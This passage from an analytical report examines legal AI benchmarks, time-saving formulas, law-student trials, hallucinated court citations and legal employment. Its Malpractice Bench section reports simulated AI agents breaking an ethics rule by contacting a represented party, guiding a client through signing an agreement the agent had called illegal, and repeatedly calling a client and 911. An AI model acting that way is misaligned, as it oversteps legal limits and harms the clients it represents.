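Drozdov and colleagues also measured how much worse models do when they can't look up the law, as in the MIT survey. They gave all thirteen models the same questions without tools and allowed only one attempt. The all-pass rate fell by 22.5 points on average. Opus 4.8's all-pass rate dropped from 42.9% to 8.7%, and its partial-credit score fell from 85.4% to 63.0%.

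This makes lack of search a more plausible explanation for the survey's low legal score. Lack of search probably lowered scores less in the survey, though, because its graders may not have checked citations.

The benchmark also suggests that the survey's 700-word limit wasn't a serious obstacle, at least for research questions. The attorneys' model answers average 536 words. The agents usually wrote more, mostly because they recited background and explained undisputed points. Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words.

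#### Conflicting authorities

Every model did worse when it had to reconcile several legal authorities, for example when courts disagree, states have different rules or two sets of regulations interact. Averaged over all models, the all-pass rate was 20.4% on these questions and 29.9% on the others. Longer rubrics don't explain the gap, since these questions had slightly fewer criteria than the rest.

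Questions about whether a rule is still good law were about as hard as the average question. This is a little surprising, as outdated law is a common worry about legal research done by AI. The agents could search, though, so they didn't have to rely on what they had learned in training.

The real penalty for conflicting authorities may be larger, because Drozdov and colleagues included only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on.

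Results also varied by area of law, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law. Family law differs widely between states, which might partly explain its low score, but that category has only 45 questions.

#### More work didn't mean better answers

Opus 4.8 had the highest score in the paper and took the fewest turns, about 12 per question. Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 turns, made 112 tool calls and scored 15.5%. GPT-5.5 cost $7.34 per question, more than twice as much as Opus 4.8, and scored slightly lower. A higher cost didn't guarantee a higher score among newer models either. On the November leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 55.3%, at 59 cents and $23.06 per question.

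These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show that extra work is useless for a given model. A weak model may search a hundred times because it fails to identify the answer in the results. In the trajectories that Drozdov and colleagues examined, stronger agents read and verified sources rather than searching repeatedly.

### Is all-pass the right standard for legal work?

Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price of the deal or surface after closing. Vals AI similarly argues that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it seems sound.

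Partial credit also makes weak models look much better than they are. On Legal Research Bench, GPT-5.4-mini earned 68.0% of the available points and Opus 4.8 earned 85.4%, but their all-pass rates were 12.6% and 42.9%.

The case for partial credit is that law firms rarely send out a draft without review. Harvey's tasks call for a draft that a partner will check, and a partner who gets a memo with two omissions can send it back with two comments. Under all-pass scoring, that memo earns no more than a blank page. This scoring also gives a formatting error the same weight as a missed risk, since Harvey's criteria include both.

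How much a draft helps depends on how hard its omissions are to find. A model that meets 96.3% of criteria misses about two out of 57 on average, but the partner doesn't know which two. If finding them means reading the whole file again, the draft has saved much less time than one would expect from a 96.3% score.

A standard between the two would count an answer as a success if it gets the main conclusion right. Legal Research Bench allows a rough estimate of how often models meet this standard, because attorneys gave the highest weight to the central legal conclusion and other key points. Averaged over all thirteen models, 70.5% of answers met every high-weight criterion, but only 27.2% passed in full. A lawyer who plans to check the details might reasonably care more about the 70.5%.

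#### AI judges and attorneys

An AI model grades the answers in both benchmarks, so its errors affect the scores. Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three candidate AI judges mark 341 rubric items. The attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time, and the chosen judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the attorneys' majority view 87.4% of the time.

That is reassuring, but the comparison slightly overstates the judge's reliability, because the majority view of three attorneys varies less than a single attorney's. On whole answers, where one disputed item can decide the result, the judge agreed with the majority 86.7% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the attorneys.

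Small grading errors matter more when the rubric is long. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of correctly met criteria at random, a perfect answer to a 57-criterion task would pass only 56% of the time (0.99<sup>57</sup>). Some of the failures on Harvey's benchmark may therefore be the judges' mistakes. Judges can also wrongly accept missing points, which raises the pass rate, and it is unclear which kind of error is more common on this benchmark.

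#### How lawyers would score

Neither Harvey's initial results nor the Legal Research Bench paper includes lawyers' own attempts at the tasks, so the 27% and 56% figures don't show how far AI is from human performance. Attorneys who disagree on about one rubric item in six would probably fail many of each other's memos.

AI looks much better in comparisons that include lawyers. In a Stanford study, sixteen law professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing who wrote them. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). An earlier Vals AI study of legal research compared AI with lawyers using traditional methods. Three legal products and ChatGPT matched or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI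 Now Outperform Lawyers*.

These results are compatible with low all-pass rates, because a short answer can beat a professor's without being complete, and neither study involved assembling a long document from a client file.

### Other law-only tests

The training-data company micro1 has published three legal benchmarks that give partial credit, and Zhang and colleagues, who work for micro1, summarize them. The best models scored 58% on contract review, 50% on negotiating software contracts over several rounds, and 51% on long legal matters. No model fully completed any of the long matters. These scores are far below the 96.3% on Harvey's benchmark, probably because micro1's criteria are harder.

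Performance also varied by type of contract. Seven models averaged 63.6% on commercial leases and 50.3% on research partnerships. Leases tend to follow standard forms, which may help models score higher on them.

Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures evaluated 23 models on legal help for people who can't afford a lawyer. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services but did better at explaining the law, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026).

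### Malpractice Bench: representing a simulated client

*Malpractice Bench* (2026), a test released in December by the private AI company Litil Labs, includes the clients, opposing lawyers and missing documents that most tests leave out. Each case starts with an email from a client and runs for up to 200 turns of emails, phone calls and court filings, with AI agents playing the other people. The clients forget attachments, misremember facts and ask for things that would hurt their own case.

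The company ran eleven models on six cases, for 641 simulated representations. A representation counted as clean only if the model did all the required investigation and filing, followed the client's instructions accurately and broke no ethics rules. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate of clean representations at 26.7%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 26.3%.

Astra did a good deal of strong work before one of its failures. Its client was buying a company and asked whether to release $1.365 million from escrow, where a neutral party held the money until both sides met their obligations. Astra found that the seller had tested the wrong software and stopped the payment. It then learned on a phone call that the seller had a lawyer, but emailed the seller's president directly anyway. Rule 4.2 of the American Bar Association's model rules forbids a lawyer from discussing a matter with someone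 who has a lawyer in it, unless that lawyer consents or the law allows it. Astra might well have passed under a rubric that checked only its advice on the escrow money.

Fable 5.2 failed differently in a case about a severance agreement. It spotted an illegal waiver and told the client not to sign. But when she said money was tight, it guided her line by line through signing the agreement.

Some models behaved far more strangely than others. When asked to review a four-page severance agreement, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called its client 173 times in one run and tried 85 times to dial 911. Astra made three calls in the same case.

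The failures are informative, but the percentages are weak evidence about legal work in general. Each model made up to 60 attempts across the six cases, so 26.7% probably means 16 of 60 runs. The margin of error would be about 11 points if the runs were independent, and about 35 if every run of a case came out the same way. Astra and Fable 5.2 are effectively tied.

Another reason for caution is that Litil Labs sells AI services and wrote the release in a joking, promotional style. It also chose the six cases itself and simulated the clients and opposing parties, who may be easier or harder to deal with than real people. It reports no results for human lawyers.

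The results also differ from those on Harvey's benchmark. Fable 5.2 nearly matched the leader on Malpractice Bench, but it passed only 5.0% of tasks in Vals AI's November run of Harvey's benchmark, where GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3%. A firm that used one of these rankings to choose a model could easily pick a poor one for a different kind of work.

### What these tests show about task length

None of these benchmarks reports how long a lawyer would take on each task, so they can't be used to calculate how AI's success rate changes with task length. The four hours of attorney time per Legal Research Bench question went into writing and reviewing it, not answering it.

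The closest substitute for task length is the number of grading criteria. On Legal Research Bench, answers met every criterion 41.8% of the time on questions with six or fewer criteria and 15.2% of the time on those with thirteen or more. In a statistical model that controls for area of law, number of sources and conflicting authorities, each extra criterion lowers the odds of meeting them all by 11%. If longer legal tasks have more requirements, we would expect success by this standard to fall with length, even though the MIT survey found almost no decline for legal tasks.

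Pass rates could fall steeply as the number of criteria grows. A model that meets each criterion 98% of the time, with independent errors, would pass 89% of tasks with six criteria and 32% of tasks with 57. Its log-odds of passing would drop by 2.8 for a roughly tenfold increase in criteria, compared with a slope of -1.08 in the software data. The decline would be less steep if errors were clustered.

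Comparing the two benchmarks doesn't show how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. To get its score, the best model on Legal Research Bench would need about 93.7% reliability on each of nine criteria, while the leader on Harvey's benchmark would need about 97.7% on each of 57. Harvey's criteria seem to be smaller and easier, so a task with six times as many of them isn't six times as long.

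## How much time AI saves when a lawyer must check it

A law firm deciding whether to use a model mostly cares about hours, and a success rate is only one part of that calculation. Suppose a lawyer prompts a model for a draft, reviews the draft, and does the work by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$E = M + R + (1-p)H$$

*M* is the time spent prompting, *R* is the time spent reviewing, *H* is the time the task takes by hand, and *p* is the success rate (the share of drafts the lawyer can use). The lawyer always spends *M* and *R*, and also spends *H* when the draft fails.

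Legal tasks in the MIT survey take about ten hours on average, and models succeed at about half of them. For a ten-hour task with a 50% success rate, prompting takes 0.2 hours (12 minutes), and doing the work by hand when the model fails adds five hours on average. If review takes two hours, the expected total is 7.2 hours, a saving of 2.8 hours. If review takes five hours, the expected total is 10.2 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without the model.

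### The break-even success rate

Using the model saves time when *E* is less than *H*. Subtracting *H* from both sides of that inequality and rearranging gives

$$p > \frac{M + R}{H}$$

So the model saves time on average only if its success rate is higher than the time spent prompting and reviewing divided by the time the task takes by hand. The table applies this to the ten-hour task.

| Review time | Break-even success rate | Expected hours if *p* = 27% | If *p* = 50% | If *p* = 90% |
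|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12% | 8.5 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 hours | 22% | 9.5 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 hours | 52% | 12.5 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| 8 hours | 82% | 15.5 | 13.2 | 9.2 |

The 27% column shows roughly the best all-pass rate on Harvey's benchmark. Even at that rate, the model saves a little time if review is quick.

Better models can't remove the time a lawyer spends on review. If the model always succeeded but the lawyer still checked everything, the task would take *M* + *R*, which is 2.2 hours with a two-hour review and 5.2 hours with a five-hour one. The speedup is therefore at most about 4.5 times with the two-hour review and 1.9 times with the five-hour one.

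Short tasks can be hard to speed up. If a letter takes 30 minutes to write by hand, 12 minutes of prompting and 6 minutes of review use up 60% of that time, so the model has to succeed on more than 60% of attempts to save time on average.

A lawyer could also reject a bad draft and prompt again instead of taking over. If each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, the lawyer needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and the expected time is (*M* + *R*)/*p*. This is less than *H* under the same condition as before, so trying again doesn't save time on a task below the break-even rate, but it increases the savings on a task above it. In the example with a two-hour review, the expected time falls from 7.2 hours to 4.4.

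#### GDPval's version

Patwardhan and colleagues used the same formula for GDPval, except that *M* was the model's running time and *p* was its win rate against a professional. On average, the professional took 404 minutes to do a task, and a grader took 109 minutes to assess the output. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professional. Including the time to review its outputs and redo the losing ones, the estimated speedup was only 1.12 times, or 1.39 times if the expert kept trying the model.

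With these numbers, AI saves time only if its win rate is above about 27%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have been slower than working by hand (0.87 times the speed). These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would do better on the same calculation.

The estimated speedup depends heavily on which outputs count as successes. If they include every GPT-5 output that was at least acceptable, roughly 82% of the total, the speedup would be about 2.2 times. Some of those outputs would still need edits, so the true speedup is probably between 1.12 and 2.2 times.

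Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time a supervisor spends reviewing human work. A law firm partner would normally review an associate's memo too. If that review takes two hours, the memo takes 12 hours without AI rather than 10, and the break-even rate for a model whose drafts take five hours to review falls from 52% to 43%.

#### Drafts that are worth fixing

The formula assumes that a failed draft is worthless, but a lawyer would usually repair a memo that omits one issue rather than start again. If a repair takes *F* hours, the last term becomes (1 − *p*)*F*. With a five-hour review and a four-hour repair, the ten-hour task takes 0.2 + 5 + 2 = 7.2 hours, so the model saves time after all. Whether AI saves time therefore depends on both how many drafts fail and how long they take to fix.

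### The cost of errors that review misses

So far the lawyer has caught every bad draft. Suppose instead that review catches a share *c* of them, and that each one it misses costs the equivalent of *L* hours of work, for example in lost fees, sanctions or harm to the client. The expected cost is then

$$E = M + R + (1-p)\,[\,cH + (1-c)L\,]$$

In the example with a two-hour review, if the lawyer catches 90% of bad drafts, the expected total is 6.7 + 0.05*L* hours, where *L* is the loss from a missed error, measured in hours of the lawyer's time. The model is worth using only if *L* is less than 66 hours, or about $5,000 at the median pay for US lawyers.

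Lawyers also make mistakes, so only the extra errors that get through with the model count against it, which raises this limit. If the lawyer working alone would make an equally serious error 2% of the time, the expected total for doing the work by hand is 10 + 0.02*L* hours, and the model is worth using as long as *L*, the loss from a missed error, is less than 110 hours.

The same formula shows how long a lawyer should spend on review. Suppose a third hour of review raises the share of bad drafts caught from 90% to 96%. This adds 1.3 hours of work on average, including the time to redo the extra drafts caught, and is worthwhile if a missed error does harm equivalent to more than about 43 hours of work. A light review makes sense for an internal summary but not for a court filing. These catch rates are illustrative, and none of the experiments with law students measured them directly.

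### Experiments with law students

Randomized experiments measure the time saved more directly, because they count the time people spend reading and correcting the model's output. Nearly all the participants so far have been law students.

#### GPT-4 in 2023

The first experiments used GPT-4 and are now mainly of historical interest. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4's help. It improved their answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not to complex essay questions, and its effect depended heavily on how good the student was to begin with.

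*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized controlled trial of AI help on realistic legal work, run in the summer of 2023. Sixty students at the University of Minnesota did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, with or without GPT-4. The students had several hours of training with the model beforehand, and the researchers graded the results without knowing who had used it.

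| Task | Change in time | Change in quality (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | −24.1% | +0.17 |
| Contract | −32.1% | +0.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | −21.1% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | −11.8% | −0.07 |

GPT-4 consistently saved students time but changed the quality of their work only slightly. On the tasks where it helped most, the weakest students improved the most, while fast and slow students saved about the same amount of time. It saved the least time on the memo, which probably required the most legal analysis, and the memos written with it were slightly worse.

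Choi and colleagues called their results a lower bound on how much AI could speed up legal work, since the tools would improve and lawyers would get more than a few hours of practice. That is reasonable for drafting but less clear for the whole job, because the students in the experiment didn't have to sign the documents or answer for them in court.

#### A reasoning model and a legal research tool

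The follow-up compared two newer kinds of tool. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, works through a problem before answering. Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it looks up legal sources and bases its answer on them. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan took part. Each completed two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, according to Michigan Law (2025), and the researchers randomized which tool went with which task.

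Both tools cut the time on five of the six tasks, Vincent by 14% to 37% and o1-preview by 12% to 28%. Unlike GPT-4, they also clearly improved quality, on four of the six tasks. The gains were 8% to 15% for Vincent and 10% to 28% for o1-preview, mostly in clarity, organization and professionalism. Only o1-preview improved the depth of the legal analysis, on three tasks. Neither improved the one transactional task, a non-disclosure agreement. The evidence on accuracy was mixed.

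The study's most quoted result is the gain in productivity, which combines time and quality. The early version reported gains of up to 140% for o1-preview. The published version, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), reports statistically significant gains of 50% to 130% across both tools. These figures are hard to reconcile with the separate results for time and quality. Even if the largest time saving and the largest quality gain for o1-preview had occurred on the same task, quality per hour would have risen by only about 78%. The higher figures may come from averaging each student's ratio of quality to time, which gives a lot of weight to people who finished very quickly. The time savings are easier to interpret, and a firm planning its staffing should probably use those.

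The researchers found 11 hallucinations (invented or false material) in the work done with o1-preview and 3 in the work done with Vincent. If every student finished every task, there were about 254 submissions per tool, so at most about 4% of the o1-preview submissions contained a hallucination. These errors remained after whatever checking the students did. With only 14 hallucinations, the difference between the tools could be chance, though a split this uneven would be fairly unusual if hallucinations were equally likely with both.

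Two law firms and the two law schools funded the work. OpenAI and vLex gave students free access to their tools but no money.

#### The 2026 experiments

Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, also at Minnesota, tested whether relying on AI weakens lawyers' own reasoning, which would make them worse at checking its work. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the design. About 100 students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo summarizing a rule from five legal sources, and half could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them then answered questions about the material and wrote a second memo applying the rule to new facts, both without AI. They then had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

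The students who used Gemini for the first memo finished faster, and their work was 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also wrote better second memos without it and understood the material no worse. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that a good first memo gave these students a stronger base. Participants could consult their first memo while writing the second, so some of the benefit may have come from better notes rather than from knowing more.

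The revision stage went less well. Students with weak drafts often improved them, but some with strong drafts made them worse. This suggests that the people best able to judge a model's output don't automatically benefit from it. The task resembles what a busy lawyer might do an hour before a deadline, and the researchers advise against using AI when tired or short of time.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026) reports a trial that is closer to pure checking. Reviewers assessed requests for default judgments in debt cases, in which a court rules for the creditor because the debtor never responded, using a tool that highlights and cites relevant passages. The paper reports significant gains in both speed and accuracy, and suggests that it may be the first study of people and AI working together on a legal task to find both. However, deciding whether court papers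 meet fixed requirements is a narrow task, and a reviewer can see from the highlighted passage whether the tool is right.

#### What these savings are worth

In the 2023 and 2025 trials, AI reduced the time spent on most tasks by 12% to 37%. At that rate, a ten-hour task would take 6.3 to 8.8 hours, a range that includes the formula's estimate of 7.2 hours with a two-hour review. The comparison is rough because the trial tasks were much shorter than ten hours.

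The savings may be larger today, because models have improved a great deal since o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they may be smaller in practice, because the timers stopped when the students handed in their work. The results therefore leave out the hours a supervisor would have spent checking the work and the cost of the errors left in it.

### Invented and misread sources

A lawyer has to check AI research partly because models invent sources. Companies that sell legal research databases tried to fix this with retrieval-augmented generation. In a 2025 article, Magesh and colleagues found that these companies' tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports a rate of 43% for GPT-4.

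Those products have since changed, so the rates are out of date, but even at those rates errors add up quickly. If a memo relied on ten answers, each with an independent 17% chance of containing a hallucination, there would be about an 84% chance that at least one did.

Working lawyers had similar problems in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), a study with the public defender's office in New Jersey. Experienced defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies. The main failures were wrong citations, incomplete answers and a poor grasp of nuanced legal contexts. A lawyer can find wrong citations by checking the sources, but the other two failures are harder to spot because the answer may cite only real cases.

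#### The count of court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that it contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. At the end of December 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the number at 712.

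The number of cases in the database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem overall. That may be right, but the decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because some cases are added late. The four quarters total 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from before 2026. The database had only 712 in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then. The recent quarters will probably grow in the same way, which could erase much of the drop.

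Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US cases on October 12, 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The number involving lawyers still rose, from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In the UK, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classed 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected cases as involving people or companies without a lawyer, and 18 as involving lawyers or their firms.

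#### Typical sanctions

Many of the cases end with a warning. Of the 587 US cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found that 158 (27%) had a financial penalty or fee award of more than a dollar. The median was $3,000 and the largest, in an Oregon case, was $110,204. Professional sanctions applied in 116 cases (20%).

Courts have generally been harsher with lawyers who tried to hide the problem. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 after making misleading statements about invented cases. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized.

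Some penalties go beyond fines. In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The plaintiffs presumably had to find another lawyer. Supervising lawyers can be penalized too. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief and fined two of them, but not the third, who had received the filing at the last minute.

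A score of 90% would be good on a benchmark that averages its criteria, but a court can still sanction a lawyer for the errors. In a New York appeal with 23 fake citations, a lawyer argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake material, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

The median payment of $3,000 is what a median lawyer earns in about 39 hours, which is below the 66-hour limit in the example above. A typical fine wouldn't cancel out the time saved even if every missed error led to one, but losing a client's case could easily do so.

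#### What the record can and cannot show

The database shows that invented sources regularly reach courts, that experienced professionals submit them, and that buying a specialist tool doesn't prevent this. In about 80% of the US cases involving lawyers, the record doesn't identify the tool. Vaquill found that ChatGPT was the tool named most often, but roughly 30 to 40 cases named a product sold to lawyers.

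The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because its case count is roughly the product of three unknown numbers: how many filings are written with AI, the share of those that contain invented material, and the share of those that lead to a written decision. A falling count could mean that lawyers check more carefully, or that judges have grown tired of writing about the problem. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the recorded cases are a tiny share of US litigation, but that the ones courts fail to notice are more dangerous.

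The record also covers only one kind of legal work. Opponents and judges look for invented cases in briefs, but a wrong clause in a contract may go unnoticed for years, and bad advice to a client may never come to light. Charlotin's count could also overstate AI errors, because it includes some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

In science, by contrast, researchers can check a full set of references. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. That is more than one in 760, even if all 111 million were from 2025. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings would give the error rate that Charlotin's database can't, although it would still miss real cases that a brief describes wrongly.

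### Why checking legal work takes so long

To check one citation properly, a lawyer has to confirm that the case exists, find the passage, read enough around it to see whether it supports the point, and make sure no later decision has overruled it. If a brief cites 30 authorities, the check takes two hours at four minutes each and five hours at ten minutes each. In the ten-hour example, AI would save 2.8 hours with the faster check and nothing with the slower one.

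Confirming that a case exists is quick, but the database also records false quotations and misrepresented decisions, which a lawyer can only find by reading the opinion. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer whose brief contained quotations that did not appear in the real cases it cited. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. This lawyer headed the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and over 200 trained staff, and had to pay a $2,500 penalty personally.

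Omissions are worse because a reviewer can't find them just by checking what the draft says. A personal injury specialist who reads the supermarket memo will notice that the filing deadline is missing, but a lawyer new to the field has to research the question again to know what should be there. Review then takes nearly as long as doing the work, and the break-even success rate approaches 100%. Review is therefore fastest for people who already know the subject, which limits how much a firm can save by having junior lawyers use AI for unfamiliar work.

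This is one reason to be careful with GDPval's 109 minutes. Its graders could see what the model had left out because they also had a professional's version, which a lawyer at work would not have. But comparing two documents may have taken the graders longer than checking one.

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that how easy an AI's legal work is to evaluate depends on whether there is a clear right answer and whether the reviewer can see the relevant information. The tasks that would change the profession most, such as those requiring judgment, tend to be the hardest to evaluate, so people are most likely to overestimate how well AI does them. In the formula, *R* is largest, and *p* most uncertain, for the work that costs clients the most.

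Other people do some of the checking too. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* quotes one judge's complaint that invented citations "have required this court to spend excessive time." Opposing lawyers also have to look for cases that don't exist. The formula leaves out the time these people spend, so a tool can save one lawyer time and still increase the total time spent.

### What could make checking cheaper

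The most promising evidence is for tools that direct a reader to the right part of the original document. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) had 206 law students work with legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries made no difference. A plausible reason is that a careful reader still has to check a summary against the complaint, whereas highlights mark the complaint's own words. The default judgment trial, which also used highlights and citations, fits this pattern.

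A tool that linked each claim to the exact supporting passage might cut the time to check each authority from ten minutes to four. For the brief with 30 authorities, this would save three hours, as much as raising the model's success rate from 50% to 80% on the ten-hour task.

Automatic citation checkers address a smaller part of the problem. Charlotin built one called PelAIkan, which *AI Hallucination Cases* describes as an automated reference checker that also detects hallucinations. A program that compares citations with a complete database should catch almost every invented case, and it takes so little effort to run that lawyers have little reason to skip it. But if it saves two minutes on each of 30 authorities, it cuts a five-hour review to four hours and the expected time from 10.2 hours to 9.2. Checking whether a case supports a claim requires judgment. Another model could do it,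 but it might make the same mistake as the first.

Researchers have also started to work on omissions. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that hallucinations will occur and tries to show the reviewer which facts a summary of witness testimony omits and which of its claims lack support. This is easier for a deposition than for legal research because everything the summary should contain is in one transcript.

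A lawyer could also spend less time checking a model that has proved reliable. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows this to some extent, since the level of verification it requires depends on the tool and the task. But it is hard to know when less checking is safe. If one in 200 of a model's memos contains an error, a lawyer who checks 20 of them in full has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, and so probably couldn't tell it from a model that never fails. Firms could pool their results to get a better estimate, but it would apply only to similar work and to that version of the model.

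Courts are making some checks compulsory. One state now requires people who file documents to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited," according to UNC Law Library. A rule like this sets a minimum *R* for court filings, however good the models become.

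## What has changed in law firms and legal employment

If AI makes legal work much faster, the effects should eventually show up in court filings, legal bills and the number of lawyers. In a November 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues looked for these effects in the United States, using federal court records, Census data on where lawyers work, household spending data, and law firms' reported revenue and hours. Their employer, micro1, publishes benchmarks, but the results on courts, jobs and revenue don't depend on them.

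### More people are going to court without a lawyer

The clearest change is among people who represent themselves. Excluding prisoner petitions, the share of federal civil cases with a party who had no lawyer ranged from 9.5% to 12.1% between 2005 and 2022. It rose to 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025.

Things other than AI could raise this share, such as a change in court fees. To filter these out, Zhang and colleagues used prisoners' petitions in the same districts as a comparison group. Prisoners have long represented themselves in about 90% of cases, and they presumably have little access to chatbots. The estimated effect is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

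$$\text{effect} = (N_{2025} - N_{2022}) - (P_{2025} - P_{2022})$$

Across 89 districts, the share of non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the same share for prisoners' petitions, or by 5.7 points after adjusting for an upward trend before 2022. The non-prisoner share itself rose by 5.2 points, so roughly a fifth of the 6.6 comes from a fall in the prisoners' share, which is harder to attribute to AI.

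The difference between types of case is better evidence that AI is involved. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38% in civil rights suits, where the plaintiff has to write a complaint. In California's small-claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form, filings didn't rise. Still, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use the timing to separate the effect of AI from other gradual changes over the same years.

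Lawyers don't seem to have lost much work to people who represent themselves. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, self-represented cases grew by 86%, but cases in which every party had a lawyer also grew by 21%. Household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12.1% above its pre-2020 trend after inflation, although most of the increase came in 2021, before ChatGPT. Many of the new litigants might otherwise have dropped their claims. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often, so cheaper drafting hasn't necessarily helped people win.

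### Companies haven't sped up the move to in-house lawyers

A company could use AI to do more of its own legal work. Suppose it needs *q* contracts reviewed each year. A law firm charges *p* per contract, while the company's own lawyers cost *c* per contract plus a fixed *F* per year for expertise and supervision. In Zhang and colleagues' model, doing the work in-house is cheaper if

$$q > \frac{F}{p - c}$$

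Suppose an in-house legal team has a fixed cost of $200,000 a year plus $1,000 per contract, and a law firm charges $5,000 per contract. The company saves money by doing the work in-house if it has more than 50 contracts a year. If AI halves only the in-house cost per contract, that threshold falls to about 44. If AI also halves the law firm's price, the threshold rises to 100, and a company with 70 contracts a year would save money by sending them to the law firm. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether AI will move work in-house or to law firms.

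Among lawyers employed in the private sector, the share working outside the legal industry rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, and had hardly changed by 2024, when it was 29.0%. These figures leave out partners and the self-employed, but including them doesn't show a clear acceleration after 2022 either.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the industries that adopted AI fastest hired more in-house lawyers. Across 19 industries, each extra percentage point of AI use was associated with a 0.4% fall in the number of in-house lawyers, with a standard error of 1.1%. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large change in either direction. For a ten-point rise in AI use, the plausible range runs from about 23% fewer in-house lawyers to 20% more. The measure counts AI use anywhere in a business, so a retailer that uses AI only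 in its warehouses counts as an adopter.

Headcount also might not show work moving from law firms to in-house teams. If AI lets ten in-house lawyers do what used to take twelve, a company can take work back from its law firm without hiring anyone.

### Rates rose, and clients moved to cheaper firms

The largest US law firms raised revenue by 13.0% in 2025, while their billable hours grew by only 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues take the revenue figure from the 100 highest-earning firms, known as the Am Law 100, and the hours figure from 50 of those firms. Rates at these firms rose about 9%. The remaining three points or so of revenue growth may come from foreign offices and fees that firms don't charge by the hour, which the revenue figure also includes.

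Most of the data on hours and rates comes from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software and so has an interest in how firms see AI. However, these figures are financial results from 184 firms, which makes them more reliable than opinion surveys. The company's *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) finds that the average firm raised its rates by 7.3% in 2025, when inflation was around 3%.

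Clients nevertheless paid less per hour on average than in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters, because they moved work to cheaper firms. Standard rates passed $1,000 an hour at the Am Law 100 and were around $600 elsewhere. In the second half of the year, hours grew nearly 5% at midsize firms and less than 2% at the Am Law 100. Companies were already moving work to cheaper firms in 2022 and 2023, so AI can't have started the trend.

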